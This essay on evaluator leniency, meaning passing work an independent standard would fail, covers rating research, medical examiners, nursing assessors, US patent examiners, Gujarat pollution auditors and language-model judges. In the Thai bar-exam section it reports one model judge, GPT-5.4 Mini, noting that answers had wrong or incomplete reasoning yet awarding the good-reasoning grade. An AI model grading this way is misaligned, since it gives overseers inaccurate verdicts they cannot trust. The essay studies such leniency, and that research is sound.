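# Evaluator leniency when passing is the cheaper verdict and no reference standard binds

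## What leniency is and what a verdict costs

Evaluator leniency means passing work that an independent standard would fail, or rating work higher than that standard would. Leniency and its opposite, severity, can occur wherever one party judges the work of another, as when patent offices examine applications, auditors measure factory emissions, teachers mark essays, parole boards hear prisoners and scientists referee each other's papers. Large language models now also grade essays, compare the answers of other models, check proofs and review manuscripts, and developers use their verdicts to train further models.

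In most of these jobs, one verdict takes less work than the other. An examiner who rejects something has to find a fault, describe it, defend the finding and often face the person who receives it, while one who passes it can sign and move on. The easier verdict is risky if somebody later checks it against an independent standard, but without that check evaluators may drift towards it. Bad work can also pass for other reasons, and telling these explanations apart takes fairly strict definitions, because researchers have used "lenient" to mean several different things.

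### Lenient compared with what

The vocabulary comes from psychologists who studied how supervisors and teachers rate people. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces the idea to Kingsbury, who wrote about high and low raters in 1922, the word "lenient" to Kneeland in 1929, and the word "severe" to Ford in 1931. For Kneeland, a lenient rater was one whose marks averaged well above the midpoint of the scale. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than twenty articles from 1975 to 1977 and found that comparison with the midpoint was still by far the most popular measure. Other researchers in the same journals defined leniency as rating people higher than their behaviour warrants, or higher than some known true level of performance.

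The midpoint measure assumes that average performance belongs in the middle of the scale. Saal and colleagues pointed out that employers select and train their staff to make that assumption false. A department full of good workers ought to get high marks. Defining leniency by true performance avoids this mistake but requires a reference standard, which is something independent of the evaluator that fixes the right verdict, such as an answer key, a repeat measurement or an expert panel.

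Pass-or-fail verdicts have two error rates when judged against a reference standard. The false-pass rate is the share of bad items that the evaluator passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of good items that it fails. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 items, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad by the reference standard.

| | Good items | Bad items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes | 76 | 12 | 88 |
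| Evaluator fails | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The false-fail rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%, and the false-pass rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Machine-learning papers tend to report the complements, a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 40%. This evaluator is right about 84 items in 100, only 4 more than a person who passed everything unread.

The overall pass rate, 88% here, is a poor measure of leniency. If 97 of 100 items are good, a faultless evaluator will pass 97. If the evaluator in the table had passed 72 good items and 8 bad ones, the pass rate would have matched the true share of good work exactly, even though 40% of the bad work got through. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts from the company's coding agent. That figure alone doesn't prove leniency, since most prompts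 probably concern safe, routine commands. Better evidence comes from a test in which paid testers let through about 86% of planted dangerous commands. Anyone who knows both error rates can also calculate the true share of good items from a measured pass rate. This correction is useful with language-model judges, which are large language models that grade the output of a model or a person.

When nobody knows the truth, researchers often resort to comparing evaluators with one another. British medicine calls examiners who fail many candidates hawks and those who fail few doves. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed 142,030 marks that 1,259 examiners gave to 10,145 candidates in the clinical examination for membership of the Royal Colleges of Physicians. Average marks would not have identified the doves, because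 examiners see different candidates on different tasks, and one who happens to see strong candidates gives high marks without being lenient. But two examiners watched every encounter and marked it independently, so a systematic gap between their marks had to come from the examiners. The pairs also overlapped, with A examining alongside B and B on another day alongside C, so all the examiners could be placed on one scale.

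The statistical tool was a Rasch model, which expresses the log-odds of a candidate's reaching a given mark as a sum of separate parts:

log-odds = C − T − M − E

The analysis modelled the candidate's ability, the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the mark and the examiner's stringency. Candidates accounted for 87% of the variance among the main effects, examiners for about 12% and tasks for 1%. Adjusting marks for stringency would have moved 2.6% of candidates from fail to pass and 1.5% from pass to fail. Stringency has had a much larger effect in other examinations. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 test of communication skills in which examiner stringency accounted for 44% of the variance in scores, more than four times the share due to the students' ability.

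Comparisons among examiners cannot detect a drift toward leniency that all of them share. If every examiner had relaxed by the same amount, the gaps between them would have stayed the same and the candidates would have looked more able. We would expect such a drift if all examiners find the same verdict easier to give.

Studies of language-model judges face a similar difficulty. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Portuguese essays on the 0–1000 scale of Brazil's national school-leaving examination. All twelve correlated about equally with human marks, between .47 and .56, yet their average severity differed by as much as 219 points. Correlation does not reflect such differences, because adding 100 points to every essay's score leaves it unchanged. The 219-point spread is the same whatever reference point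 one uses for severity. Whether a given judge is harsher than people is less certain, because the human marks came from essay-correction websites, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave it. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found that nine language models differed systematically in severity from human raters of hate speech, and they argue that standard evaluation practice would largely obscure this.

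### An answer that scored 1, 7 and 8

Even an official standard can leave part of a grading decision unsettled. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026), three Bar Council-trained examiners marked the same fifteen answers from a mock Thai bar examination in early 2026. Each examiner had the question, the official grading regulation and a model solution. They gave one candidate's answer 1, 7 and 8 points out of 10.

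The examiners agreed on the law and on what the candidate had written. The candidate's conclusions were right, but the answer did not cite Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code, an exception for third parties who act in good faith, which part of the question depended on. The regulation gives 0 to 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for a correct conclusion with good reasoning, but it does not specify which category applies when a decisive citation is missing. One examiner treated the omission as fatal. The other two gave credit because the candidate had made the good-faith argument in substance.

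Whether those two examiners were lenient or their colleague was severe depends on whose reading of the regulation one adopts, and nothing in the regulation decides between the readings. The disagreement was also specific to this question. On the ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (an agreement coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance). On the five answers to this question, alpha was −0.34. Twenty-six language-model judges marked the same answers from the same materials. On the three disputed answers, 22 of them gave marks in or near the generous pair's range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. It would be a mistake to report this as leniency by the models, since the generous reading may be as valid as the strict one.

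One of the 26, GPT-5.4 Mini, does deserve to be called lenient. It repeatedly noted in its justifications that a candidate's reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then put the answer in the category for good reasoning, which conflicts with any reading of the regulation. The study had only fifteen answers and three examiners, so its proportions could easily change if it were repeated, but the one answer is enough to support the conceptual point.

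### Three ways a standard fails to bind

A reference standard restrains an evaluator only when it is binding, meaning that somebody compares the verdicts with it and a mismatch changes the verdict or has consequences for the evaluator. These conditions can't be met if no standard exists, as with the gap in the Thai regulation.

A standard can also fail to bind because the evaluator never sees it. A marker without a reference answer has to solve the problem before judging an attempt at it. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the reference answer from three of their language-model judges, agreement among the three fell from an alpha of 0.77 to 0.47, and individual marks moved by up to 3.5 points. An unseen standard may still bind if someone else applies it afterwards, as in a spot check, where a trusted party re-evaluates a random share of the items and rewards or corrects the evaluator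 accordingly.

An evaluator can also recognise that work falls short of the standard, pass it anyway and suffer nothing. Nurse educators call this "failure to fail". *Assessors’ Perspectives on the Failure to Fail Underperforming Nursing Students* (Taylor and Hambridge, 2026) reviews eleven studies of the people who decide whether student nurses pass their clinical placements. In one of these, a survey of 149 Australian assessors, 73.8% did not generally believe in giving students the benefit of the doubt, but 23.5% had given it sometimes or often. These figures are self-reported and nobody re-examined the students, so the actual false-pass rate is unknown.

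### The price of a fail

Verdict cost is the time, search, justification and conflict that an evaluator must bear to deliver a given verdict. In nursing placements, an assessor with an underperforming student takes on additional meetings, feedback sessions, an action plan and extensive paperwork, often with no extra time. Taylor and Hambridge found that assessors often completed documentation at home. Some students respond with complaints, and a few with aggression. Assessors also describe feeling guilty about ending someone's career. In *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023) studied similar discomfort among supervisors of trainee dermatologists in Australia, who may "keep MUM" about an unwelcome judgement and pass the trainee.

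Verdicts in this setting are also checked unevenly. Assessors reported that students had overturned their decisions on appeal. Students have reason to appeal a fail but not an undeserved pass, so the scrutiny falls mainly on fails, which were already the more burdensome verdict for assessors to give.

A small model makes the trade-off explicit. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no one has fitted it to data. An evaluator passes an item unless

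b × d × L > c

where b is the chance that the item is bad, d the chance that someone discovers a wrong pass, L the penalty for it and c the extra cost of failing the item rather than passing it. Let c be 4, b be 0.3 and L be 50. The left side is then 15 × d, and failing the item pays only if d is above about 0.27. At d = 0 the left side is zero and everything passes, however large the penalty on paper.

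Rearranging the inequality shows that an evaluator fails work only when b, the probability they assign to its being bad, exceeds c ÷ (d × L). If d, the chance of discovery, is 0.5, this threshold is 0.16. If d is 0.1, the threshold is 0.8, so the evaluator fails only work that is very probably bad. If d is below 0.08, the threshold exceeds 1, and the evaluator passes even work they know is bad.

The same arithmetic determines whether an evaluator has reason to look for faults at all. Suppose a careful reading shows for certain whether an item is bad. At d = 0.2, passing the item unread carries an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.2 × 50 = 3. Reading first, and failing the item only if it is bad, carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 plus the effort of reading, so reading is worthwhile if that effort is less than 1.8 in the same units. At d = 0.05, passing an item known to be bad carries an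 expected penalty of 2.5, which is less than the loss of 4 from failing it. Since finding a fault would not change the verdict, checking this weak removes the reason to look for faults as well as the reason to report them.

The model does not inherently favour passing. If failing is the easier verdict, c is negative, so the inequality always holds and the evaluator fails everything, including good items. Parole hearings are closer to this case, because refusal is the quicker decision. The prospect of someone discovering a wrong fail restrains such an evaluator, and a fuller model would add a term for it on the right-hand side. In nursing, where failed students appeal, that prospect also pushes evaluators towards passing.

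The model's weakest assumption is that the evaluator cares only about penalties. Suppose a wrong pass also hurts the evaluator's conscience or professional pride by an amount g, whether or not anyone finds out. The condition for failing becomes b × (d × L + g) > c, and with the numbers above, a g of about 13.4 is enough to make failing worthwhile even at d = 0. Many assessors seem to feel something like this. In the Australian survey, 12% passed underperforming students in first year, 4.7% in second year and 1.3% in final year. We would expect this pattern if assessors feel worse about a wrong pass the sooner the student will be looking after patients unsupervised, though some of the weakest students may have left by the final year.

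### Four accounts of leniency

Effort is one of several explanations for leniency. Evaluators may pass bad work because finding and reporting faults takes effort (the effort account) or because they cannot see the faults (the competence account). They may also pass it because someone rewards a pass, such as a client who pays the auditor or an institution that needs graduates (the pressure account), or because they have a trained habit of approving (the agreeableness account). These accounts predict different changes in the false-pass rate when one condition changes.

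| Account | More time | More skill | No reward for passing | Checks with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Falls | Falls if skill speeds up the search | No change | Falls |
| Competence | Little change | Falls | No change | Little change, unless the evaluator learns from corrections |
| Pressure | No change | No change | Falls | Falls if the penalty outweighs the reward |
| Agreeableness | Little change | Little change | No change | Little change until retraining alters the habit |

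Some of these tests do not distinguish well between explanations for leniency. Checks should reduce leniency whether it comes from saving effort or from pressure. A reference answer reveals faults to an evaluator who could not have found them and shortens the search for one who could, so an improvement after providing it could equally reflect a lack of competence or a reluctance to spend effort. Making failure the easier verdict separates effort from agreeableness more clearly, because an evaluator who saves effort should become severe, while one who habitually approves should continue to do so.

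McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, credits the psychologist J. P. Guilford with the first explicit argument, in 1954, that over-rating and under-rating are stable characteristics of individuals rather than merely products of the scale or the setting. There is decent evidence that leniency is stable. Among physicians who had examined at least 200 candidates, McManus and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.60 between stringency in an earlier and a later period. In *Rater leniency and performance appraisal discomfort*, a study of 178 business students who rated members of their own project groups, leniency was stable and could be predicted from a questionnaire on how uncomfortable the students found appraising others.

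Leniency can be stable without being a habit, however. A person who dreads confrontation faces a higher c every time they give a fail, so they would look lenient by temperament while responding to c each time. It is easier to argue that something is built in for language models. When Sunkavalli compared successive versions of the same models, severity shifted by up to 133 points out of 1000 under an unchanged rubric and prompt. Nobody's pay, deadline or risk of discovery had changed, so the effort account cannot explain the shift. The cause must lie in the models or in the software that serves them, which the study could not separate.

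The nursing studies contain evidence for all four accounts. Assessors lacked time, found the criteria unclear and doubted their own judgement, met resistance from students, and were reluctant to give bad news. Interviews and surveys can show that each of these occurs, but when they occur together in the same ward, a respondent's explanation is weak evidence of which one caused a particular student to pass. Estimating how much each contributes requires a setting in which one changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

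## Patent examiners with less time grant more patents

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) comes close to such a setting. Each time it promotes an examiner, it cuts the hours allowed for each application, while the law, the type of work and the bonus rules stay the same. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, two law professors, have used these cuts to estimate how much a shortage of time leads examiners to grant patents they should refuse.

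### Why a grant is the cheaper verdict

US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless they can set out a reason for rejection. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, base their hypothesis on this rule, under which the default is a grant if time runs out before the examiner has found and explained a fault. In the working-paper version, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) put the average time at nineteen hours per application, including reading it, searching, writing a rejection, answering the applicant's arguments and often interviewing the applicant's attorney.

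Some faults in a patent application take much longer to establish than others. An examiner who has read only the application can reject it for describing the invention too vaguely, or for claiming something that patents do not cover. To reject it as not new, the examiner has to find an earlier patent or publication that contains the whole invention. Rejecting it as obvious is harder still, because the examiner usually has to find several documents that each contain part of the invention and then explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

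A rejection also keeps the file open, whereas a grant closes it. The applicant can amend the claims or dispute the reasons, and even after a "final" rejection can request further examination, file a follow-on application or appeal. All this extra work is part of c in the decision model of the previous section.

The hours are a production target rather than a time limit. According to the USPTO's public slides *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), the office credits examiners with a fixed amount of time for each completed stage and compares the total with the hours they worked. An examiner who runs over on one application has to make up the time on others. In 2010 a junior examiner told consultants working for the office that this meant "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what seemed right.

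### Following examiners through their promotions

The hours an examiner gets for an application depend on its technology and on the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. Each step up the scale cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%, on the assumption that better examiners are also faster.

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones, because the people who stay and win promotion may always have been more willing to grant patents. They collected records of 1.4 million applications that were filed from March 2001 onwards and reached a final outcome by July 2012. Staff rosters, which they obtained through freedom-of-information requests, gave the grade and years of service of about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors assign applications within a technical group largely at random, so an examiner's applications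 should be about as good after a promotion as before it.

The core of the analysis is a regression:

chance of a grant = examiner + year + grade + experience

The examiner term controls for each examiner's fixed inclination to grant or refuse, and the year term controls for changes across the whole office. The grade term estimates how much more often the same examiner grants at a given grade than at GS-7, the lowest in the comparison. The authors ran the regression with and without the experience term.

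| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Change in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Same, with experience term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
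| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

An examiner at GS-14 has about half the time that the same person had at GS-7, and their grant rate is 19.0 percentage points higher. That increase is about 28% of the average grant rate of 68%. The increase is 10.8 points when the model includes a term for experience, and 9.3 points in the small group of examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14 during the period.

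Examiners also searched less. A granted patent lists the earlier documents that bear on it, and the share found by the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 points between GS-7 and GS-14, from an average of about 55%. Obviousness rejections fell by 4.4 points as a share of all rejections. Rejections for excluded subject matter or lack of usefulness, which need no search, did not fall. These changes are modest, and the citation measure covers only applications that succeeded. Still, examiners less often raised the faults that took the most work to establish, as the effort account predicts.

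### Experience, selection and lighter supervision

Promotion brings other changes, any of which might explain the extra grants. Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat had earlier found that grant rates rise steadily with an examiner's years of service. They studied 10,000 applications from a single month and had no data on promotions, so they could not tell whether experience made examiners more lenient, stricter examiners left, or examiners granted more because they had less time per application.

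Following individual examiners over time deals with the departures. Separating the effect of promotion from that of experience is harder, because an examiner's starting year and the current year together determine the years of service, so the regression cannot estimate all three freely. Frakes and Wasserman addressed this by grouping experience into two-year blocks and by using differences in how long examiners stay at a grade, especially from GS-12 upwards. With grade held constant, grant rates rose by about 8 points in the first few years and then declined, returning to their initial level among examiners with fourteen or more years of service.

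The pattern within a grade is more persuasive. Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while the examiner stayed at the new grade. At GS-14, where people stay longest, the rate was about 2 points below its initial level by the fifth or sixth year and about 7 points below it after the ninth. If examiners had gradually become lazier, the rate would have risen within each grade. Pay is also an unlikely cause, since examiners continue to get raises within a grade. The authors suggest that examiners learn to build better rejections until the next promotion takes away some of the time they need. If so, competence also affects grant rates, and examiners become less lenient as their skill grows.

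Lighter supervision is the most serious rival explanation. An examiner gains the right to sign first decisions alone at the promotion within GS-13, and the right to sign everything at GS-14, so both promotions reduce the chance that someone notices a bad grant. Grant rates were already rising before either promotion, so formal signing rights cannot explain the whole increase. But in the column with the experience term, the rate rises by 3.4 points between GS-11 and ordinary GS-13, when hours fall by about 22%, and by 5.8 points over the last two promotions, when hours fall by only 15%. Lighter review may account for some of that difference, or time may matter more when examiners have less of it.

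The authors reply that supervisors would have to relax suddenly at each promotion and then slowly become stricter again to produce the observed pattern. They also argue that an examiner who was merely shirking would have no particular reason to drop obviousness rejections. This second argument seems weak to us, since someone avoiding work would presumably drop the most laborious task first. The results establish fairly well that something about promotion makes examiners lenient, but they are weaker evidence that reduced time is the only cause.

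### Are the extra patents bad ones?

Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time mostly decide correctly. They look for signs that the extra patents are weak, because a higher grant rate might also mean that hurried examiners wrongly refuse fewer good applications.

Renewal rates are one sign that the extra patents are weaker. Owners must pay to keep a patent alive, and patents that examiners issued at GS-14 were about 21 percentage points less likely to survive the four-year renewal than those issued at GS-7, and 42 points less likely to survive the eight-year one. The authors reason that if adding patents lowers the average, the added ones must be below average. This holds only if the other patents stayed the same, and the eight-year figure suggests they did not. The authors estimate a grant rate of roughly 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so the extra patents make up about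 a quarter of what a GS-14 examiner issues. Even if owners had renewed none of them, the average renewal rate could have fallen by only about 26 points. Either the other patents became less valuable too, or the estimate partly reflects something unrelated to time. Renewal also measures commercial value, and a valid patent on a product that nobody buys will lapse.

Decisions by foreign patent offices come closer to a reference standard, because those offices apply similar rules to the same inventions. In slides for a later article, Frakes and Wasserman report on about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The foreign allowance rate was 7.0 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

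In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) applied this test more carefully to medicines. They distinguish patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as its dosage or how patients take it. Manufacturers often file secondary patents years later, which can keep generic competitors out for longer. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, but judging whether a new capsule is obvious takes more time. If time affects whether examiners grant patents, promotions should affect secondary patents most.

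After a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed fell by roughly 10 percentage points, but patents on active ingredients did not show this fall. The fall was larger when the American examiner could not have seen a European search report, which would have reduced the examiner's work. Like a reference answer, though, the report may have made up for a lack of skill as well as a lack of time.

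The paper also examines a February 2010 reform in which the office gave every examiner two more hours per application without changing anyone's grade or signing rights. The measures of validity for secondary patents improved. The reform reached every examiner at once, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other events that year. It is still useful here because examiners got more time, rather than less, and the change did not involve promotion.

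### Whether the office is right not to look harder

*Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2001) argues against giving examiners more time. Owners license or litigate very few patents, and most of the others sit unused. Lemley concludes that society would do better to pay for thorough court review of the few patents that matter than for longer examination of every application. On this view, the office is "rationally ignorant" of whether its patents are valid. Lemley can accept every finding about lenient examiners and still defend short examinations, provided that the courts find the errors and bad patents do little harm in the meantime.

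Lemley had to guess the effects of doubling examination time. He assumed it would reduce the number of patents and litigation costs by 10% each and double what applicants pay their attorneys. In their reply, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) estimate from data on 3.9 million applications that it would reduce grants by 27% and litigation costs by 44%.

In their slides, they calculate that doubling the hours on about 430,000 applications would cost the office $660 million a year in extra staff. The reform appears to pay for itself, because it would save $904 million a year: $491 million from fewer lawsuits and $112 million from fewer challenges inside the office, both at present value, and $301 million from lower attorney fees, since examiners with more time get through an application in fewer rounds.

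The savings exceed the cost only if those attorney fees are included. Without them, the savings are $603 million, and doubling the hours would lose $57 million a year. The authors say they conservatively assume no change in attorney fees in the slide comparing their estimates with Lemley's. The litigation figure is also uncertain. Estimates before discounting run from $332 million to $2.3 billion, depending on how far cases go and how much is at stake.

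The calculation leaves out most of the harm that Lemley's critics worry about, such as higher prices, licence fees for worthless patents and competitors who stay out of a market. It also leaves out any good inventions that more thorough examiners would wrongly refuse. We think the reply shows that Lemley was too pessimistic about examination in his numbers, but the two options are close on administrative costs alone.

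Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for one year's secondary drug applications would bring generic competition forward by a total of 16.9 years across all the affected drugs. The gain to buyers of existing drugs would far exceed the cost of the examiners. But they add that shorter protection could discourage companies from developing new drugs, and they leave open whether that loss would outweigh the gain.

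Some patent owners reject the debate's premise that "bad patents" are a problem. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) called more time for examiners "seemingly innocuous" but objected that this premise had itself damaged the American patent system. A plan by Frakes and Wasserman, published by the Hamilton Project (2023), a policy programme, goes beyond examiners' time. It would also limit repeat applications and replace the fee for issuing a patent with higher fees for examining it. An office that earns money when it grants patents has a reason to be lenient regardless of its examiners' workload, which is an example of the pressure account.

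### Courts as a distant reference standard

Lemley would leave it to the courts to correct examiners' mistakes. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025) cites a study in which courts found about 40% of litigated patents invalid. This figure is a poor guide to the validity of other patents, because companies tend to take a licence when a patent looks strong and fight when it looks weak.

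Few grants face this test. According to Frakes and Wasserman's slides, the 430,000 applications examined in a year lead to about 5,600 pairings of a patent with a lawsuit, or 1.3 per hundred applications, and to 378 challenges before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the office's own tribunal. Only about 4% of lawsuits reach trial. The discount Frakes and Wasserman apply to future savings implies that litigation comes around five years after examination, by which time the examiner has handled hundreds of other applications.

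A finding of invalidity also seems to have few consequences for the examiner. The office rates examiners on production, quality, meeting deadlines and professional conduct, and it scores quality through supervisors' reviews of their written decisions rather than through later rulings. It does use the rulings for training. Mondaq's *USPTO presents results of post grant outcomes pilot* describes a 2016 pilot that alerted examiners to tribunal cases on patents related to their current applications, and examiners referred to documents from those cases 46% of the time. In February 2026 USPTO began monthly training sessions based on errors revealed in tribunal proceedings. Such feedback can help examiners who lack skill, but it doesn't address a shortage of time.

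Since late 2025 the tribunal has been an even weaker check. Schliep (2026) reports in *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups* that the number of challenges collapsed at the end of that year, after the office adopted policies that discouraged them. The office's director now decides which challenges go ahead. Crouch (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Skepticism Greets Director Squires at First House Oversight Hearing* that at a congressional hearing in March, members of both parties questioned the director's practice of refusing challenges without giving reasons.

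Supervisors' reviews come much sooner than lawsuits, but GAO found that they probably overstate how well examiners follow the standards. Supervisors do not have to pick files at random. The next section examines random selection as a safeguard among pollution auditors in Gujarat. Supervisors can also leave some of the errors they find out of an examiner's rating, and an examiner can earn a passing score for quality even when every reviewed file contains an error. In the office's separate quality data for fiscal 2023, 84% of patents met all four main legal requirements, so about one in six granted patents failed at least one. Calculating the false-pass rate, the share of bad applications that were granted, would also require the number of bad applications that examiners rejected.

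### The rules on examiner time in 2025 and 2026

The USPTO still uses the scale that Frakes and Wasserman relied on. Its slides give each grade a factor, including 0.7 for GS-7, 1.0 for GS-12 and 1.35 for GS-14. Dividing the GS-12 hours in the table above by these factors gives the hours in the other rows. The standard allowance now ranges from about 19 to 35 hours, depending on the technology.

Under a new appraisal plan that took effect on 1 October 2025, examiners must reach 100% of their production target to count as fully successful, up from 95%. Production and quality each rose from 30% to 40% of the overall rating, while the weight on meeting deadlines fell from 30% to 10%. The factor for GS-15 examiners rose from 1.35 to 1.45, which cut their time per application by about 7%. Examiners now get only one automatic hour of interview time per new or renewed application and need a supervisor's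 approval for more.

Patently-O (2025), a patent law blog, linked the ease of these changes to the government's removal of examiners' union rights a month earlier. Robertson (2025), in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow*, reported that some examiners told the news service MLex that quality would slip. In GAO's focus groups, held before the new plan, nearly 50 examiners said that they put output ahead of quality. The office has reason to hurry because of its backlog of unexamined applications, which Brachmann, in *GAO Report*, puts at a record of about 838,000 in January 2025 and about 756,000 in September 2026.

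Under the plan, supervisors must carry out at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter, up from two, and check every first decision by a senior examiner before it goes out. That check can catch an application that a senior examiner allows in the first decision. But most applications are rejected at least once before any grant, and if a senior examiner allows one after the applicant replies, that decision is subject only to the quarterly in-depth reviews.

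## Pollution auditors in Gujarat before and after their readings were checked

In Gujarat, in western India, four economists and the state's pollution regulator tried a stricter check than the patent office's supervisory reviews. During 2009 and 2010, engineers returned unannounced to certain factories and repeated a random fifth of the readings that private auditors had taken there. The researchers could then measure leniency unusually directly, by comparing an auditor's reading with an independent engineer's for the same pollutant at the same outlet. The cause of the leniency is harder to establish, because the researchers also changed who chose and paid the auditors.

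### Why auditors reported a number just under the limit

The audits began with a lawsuit that farmers brought in 1995 over industrial effluent in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to submit an independent audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

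Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the audit system in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and sent their readings to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, auditors had good reason to be honest, because the board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false readings and void that auditor's reports on other plants. But nobody routinely repeated the measurements, and the board barely reviewed the reports because it considered them too unreliable to use. An official quoted in a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016) had suspected some of the auditors, "but we had no proof".

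The law set exact limits on pollution, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke. A repeat measurement would have shown whether a plant had exceeded the limit, but without one, the limit did not constrain what the auditor reported.

A reading above the limit could be expensive for the plant. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten at least once. An auditor who reported a violation could therefore expect to lose the client. The auditor could instead report a number slightly below the limit without taking a sample. That satisfied the plant, gave the board little reason to look closer, and was less conspicuous than a very low number.

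Prices suggest that many auditors did not take all the samples. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Plants in the existing system that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type, cost about 40,000. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the researchers' report to their funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had reduced or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

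### The new scheme

The researchers started with 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that seemed to need an audit. They randomly assigned half to a new scheme, then removed plants from both groups that turned out not to be subject to audits. This left 473 plants, 233 in the new scheme and 240 in the old one.

Under the new scheme, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom it had to accept. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, enough to cover proper measurement and a small profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings in visits called back-checks. Auditors knew the probability of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would choose. In the first year, the researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy, though auditors may have feared losing their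 place in the scheme.

In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks. They then combined these gaps into one score:

score = (average gap for water pollutants + average gap for air pollutants) ÷ 2

A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee remained 45,000.

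### Measuring the same chimney twice

The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and typically arrived about ten days later. They did not compete with the auditors for work, since the colleges' certificates covered a different class of plants. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old scheme. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the researchers neither sent the results to the board nor used them to set pay. Back-checks in the old scheme therefore only measured leniency, while in the new scheme they also affected the auditor's income, which made the reference standard binding.

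Auditors in the old scheme reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but 59% did in the back-checks. The auditors also placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. The plants' actual emissions therefore don't explain the cluster that auditors reported just below the limit. If plants had cleaned up only as far as the law required, or officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

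The table compares the two schemes. Its last three rows combine estimates from the paper's regressions, so they are approximate.

| Share of readings | Old scheme, auditors | Old scheme, back-checks | New scheme, auditors | New scheme, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particulates, 75–100% of limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within limit | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Water pollutants, within limit | 81.1% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 54.6% |
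| Air pollutants, within limit | 89.7% | 58.6% | 69.7% | 73.1% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old scheme passed 28.8 percentage points more readings than the back-checks did. In the new scheme the excess was 5.4 points, hence the finding that false reports of compliance fell by 81%. The excess disappeared for air but was still nearly 11 points for water. Auditors in the new scheme also still reported too many particulate readings just under the limit.

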